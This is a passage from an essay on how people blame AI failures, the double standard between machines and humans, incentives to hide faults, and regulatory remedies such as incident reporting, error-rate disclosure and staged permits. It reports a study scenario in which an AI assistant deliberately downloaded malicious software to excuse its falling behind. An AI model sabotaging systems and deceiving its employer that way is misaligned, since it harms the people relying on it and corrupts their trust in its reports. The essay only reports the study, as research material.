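If a hidden fault has a one in five chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it has to be more than four times the cost of disclosing it to deter companies from doing so. If public anger doubles the cost of disclosure, the penalty has to double too. Cruise's penalties for withholding information were tiny compared with the value of its permits, though the concealment probably also made the permits harder to recover.

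A company can also avoid looking for faults. Reed and colleagues point out that when one regulator requires monitoring, the results can become evidence for other regulators. A bank that finds bias in its own system may have documented breaches of financial rules, data protection law and the EU's AI Act.

Baidu's robotaxis returned to some of Wuhan's outlying districts in August, about four months after the failure. According to the Chinese news site FintecDaily, by early September the company still hadn't published the specific cause or said what it had changed. That makes it harder for other companies to check whether their cars have the same fault.

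Anger at one system can also hurt developers who did nothing wrong. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) told people about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In their second experiment, with 684 participants, people who read about an AI assistant thought worse of AIs in general, but people who read about a human assistant did not think worse of humans in general. Yet participants judged the AI assistant less harshly than the human one, the reverse of the first experiment. The story was about deliberate wrongdoing, but if mistakes have a similar effect, a careless developer could escape some of the blame while its careful competitors share the damage to AI's reputation.

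Much of this may come from bad reporting rules and misplaced liability more than from strictness. Aviation is strict about safety, but American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA and usually avoid a penalty. A regulator could likewise be lenient towards a company that reports a fault promptly and severe towards one that hides it, while still insisting on a repair. But even perfect reporting wouldn't solve the problem of delay if a regulator bans a machine for one dangerous fault and nobody counts the human mistakes the machine would have prevented.

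### Blame as a diagnosis

People who blame an algorithm may be letting the engineers and executives behind it escape. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept this danger and agree that AI can't be morally responsible. But they argue that the blame still contains information about what went wrong, and they divide it into three kinds:

- Ignorance: people say they don't understand how the system reached its result, which points to a lack of transparency.
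- Diminished control: people say that they couldn't change or stop a decision, which suggests that the system has taken too much authority from humans.
- Condemnation: people say that the system did something unacceptable, which raises the question of whether anyone should use it that way.

Their main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm allegedly used to deny care that physicians had approved. The plaintiffs say the company knew that 90% of the tool's results were wrong and counted on the fact that fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. If a patient complained that nobody could change the algorithm's result, that would be a reason to investigate what those reviewers did.

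This way of classifying complaints would have suited Robodebt, where recipients' confusion about the calculation pointed to the actual fault. But the government continued the scheme despite many complaints, so classifying them better might not have changed much.

Blame is also a poor measure of how common a fault is. If 1,000 patients receive a wrong denial and fewer than 1% appeal, the company hears from fewer than ten of them. A dramatic video can produce more anger than thousands of wrong letters, and people can blame the wrong thing, as when they blamed AI for Robodebt. Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece and doesn't test the three categories. It would be useful to test whether the kind of blame people express predicts the fault investigators later find.

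### Whether a double standard is fair

Philosophers have mostly argued about transparency. In 2019 Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan rejected the demand that AI be more transparent than people. Human decisions often come from hunches, and the reasons people give afterwards may not be the real ones. They argued that if we accept this from a judge, we should accept it from software.

Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, doesn't dispute that people are just as opaque as AI systems, but argues that human minds are similar to each other and change slowly, so we have a fair idea of the mistakes a stranger might make. AI systems learn from different data, have different goals and change quickly, so one might discriminate in a way that no human would, and nobody would know to look for it.

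Copies of one system fail alike, but Hill argues that different systems may fail in very different ways. We can therefore learn a lot about each Waymo from a long driving record for Waymo's software, but little about a Tesla. Hill's argument should weaken as a particular system builds up a record. It is also at least as good a reason for more testing as for better explanations, because a machine's explanation can be as misleading as a person's.

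Mainz, Munch and Bjerring argue in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (2023) that a hospital can sometimes be right to use a machine that makes more mistakes than a doctor. One reason is speed. In an invented example, 1,000 people have a disease that is treatable only if found early. Specialists detect 95% of the cases they see but can see only 600 of these people in time, so they find 570. A program that detects 90% and can check everyone in time finds 900.

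Their other reason is cost, because a hospital can spend the savings on other patients. They cite an estimate that AI screening for diabetes could save Singapore about $15 million a year by 2050. But the savings have to do enough good. Mainz and colleagues discuss a hospital that accepts a slightly higher risk of missing stomach cancer in order to treat broken ankles better. Many philosophers would reject that trade even if the total benefit were larger.

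The answer also depends on which human we compare the machine with. Mainz and colleagues compare it with the best human who is reasonably available, since the world's leading specialist can't see every patient. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers.

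Reed and colleagues, who are lawyers, suggest a similar rule for AI agents. Where the legal standard is vague, such as reasonable care, an agent should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Professionals could then judge its work as they already judge each other's. Microsoft funded the research, and the rule would suit companies that sell agents better than a stricter rule would. The proposed rule is still a reasonable default, though it doesn't deal with many copies of an agent failing together.

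Hill's and Mainz's views are compatible. A hospital could accept a slightly less accurate program because it is faster, and still want much more evidence about how the program fails than about how a new doctor does.

### What the remedies change

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Measured human baseline | What people compare the machine with | A case study and a survey experiment |
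| Incident reporting for machines and people | How many mistakes come to light | In use for robotaxi crashes, with no good test of its effect on safety |
| Error-rate disclosure | How people interpret a single mistake | Experiments with mixed results |
| Staged permission | How much harm an unknown fault can do | In use, but without a comparison group |
| Liability for whoever controls the risk | Who has a reason to prevent mistakes | A precedent in car safety, but no test for AI |

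A human baseline would have helped in the dispute over Waymo's freeway ban, where nobody published how often people drive into closed lanes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes one used for a system in which an AI and a human evaluate tenders together. The pair gave inconsistent results in 2.8% of cases, below the 5% limit set in advance, and did no worse than pairs of humans had in the past. But consistent results can still be wrong, and a human who simply agreed with the AI would make the pair look better on this measure.

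A regulator also has to decide how many errors to allow. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, note that none of the major AI frameworks gives a number. They want a public authority to set one, as in aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years for 10,000 cars driving day and night.

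Levy and Perl would instead test the AI on many slightly altered inputs and estimate its failure rate statistically. On networks small enough for the exact rate to be calculated, their estimates came within 1% of it. The method is useful, but testing how a network classifies images would not have revealed what Baidu's cars would do without a connection.

*Embodied AI* (2025) proposes that robots carry "black boxes" to record what their sensors detected in the minutes before an accident. These recordings would help investigators, provided companies have to hand them over. Human mistakes need better records too, because a machine whose mistakes are all reported will look worse than a person whose mistakes mostly go unreported.

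Disclosing error rates has the most direct evidence. In the mock-jury experiments, it made people much more forgiving of a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI, at least in the brain-bleed case. It worked less well in a study by Longoni and colleagues, who told 502 participants that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong. Participants still thought a failure in one state was more likely to recur in another when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was (5.44 versus 4.77 on a 7-point scale). Knowing more about AI made no difference. The disclosed error rate was for benefit calculations in general, so a rate for the specific system might have had more effect.

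China has permitted robotaxis in stages since the Wuhan failure. It began authorising them again in July after a suspension of several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and Baidu restarted in Wuhan on quieter suburban roads. If a company puts new software in only 100 cars, a shared fault can stop only 100 cars. But a small trial will often miss rare faults. A fault that appears once in 10,000 days of driving has only about a 26% chance of appearing when 100 cars drive for 30 days, and probably less if the trial avoids difficult roads.

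The crashworthiness rules for American cars are a precedent for placing liability on whoever controls the risk. Kroll and colleagues describe how the car industry had earlier promoted the "three E's" of engineering, education and enforcement, which drew attention away from vehicle design.

Who controls the risk is often harder to determine for AI. Reed and colleagues argue that regulators now hold the business using an AI responsible for risks it may be unable to understand or control, because the developer and the companies that adapt the model don't share what they know. They suggest extending the rules to those suppliers. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging developers by what a "reasonable AI developer" would have done, using evidence such as the safeguards they built in. Both proposals would put more of the pressure on people who can change the software, but neither has been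 tried. Researchers may be able to learn whether this approach works by comparing how much developers test their agents before and after the EU's new product liability rules take effect.
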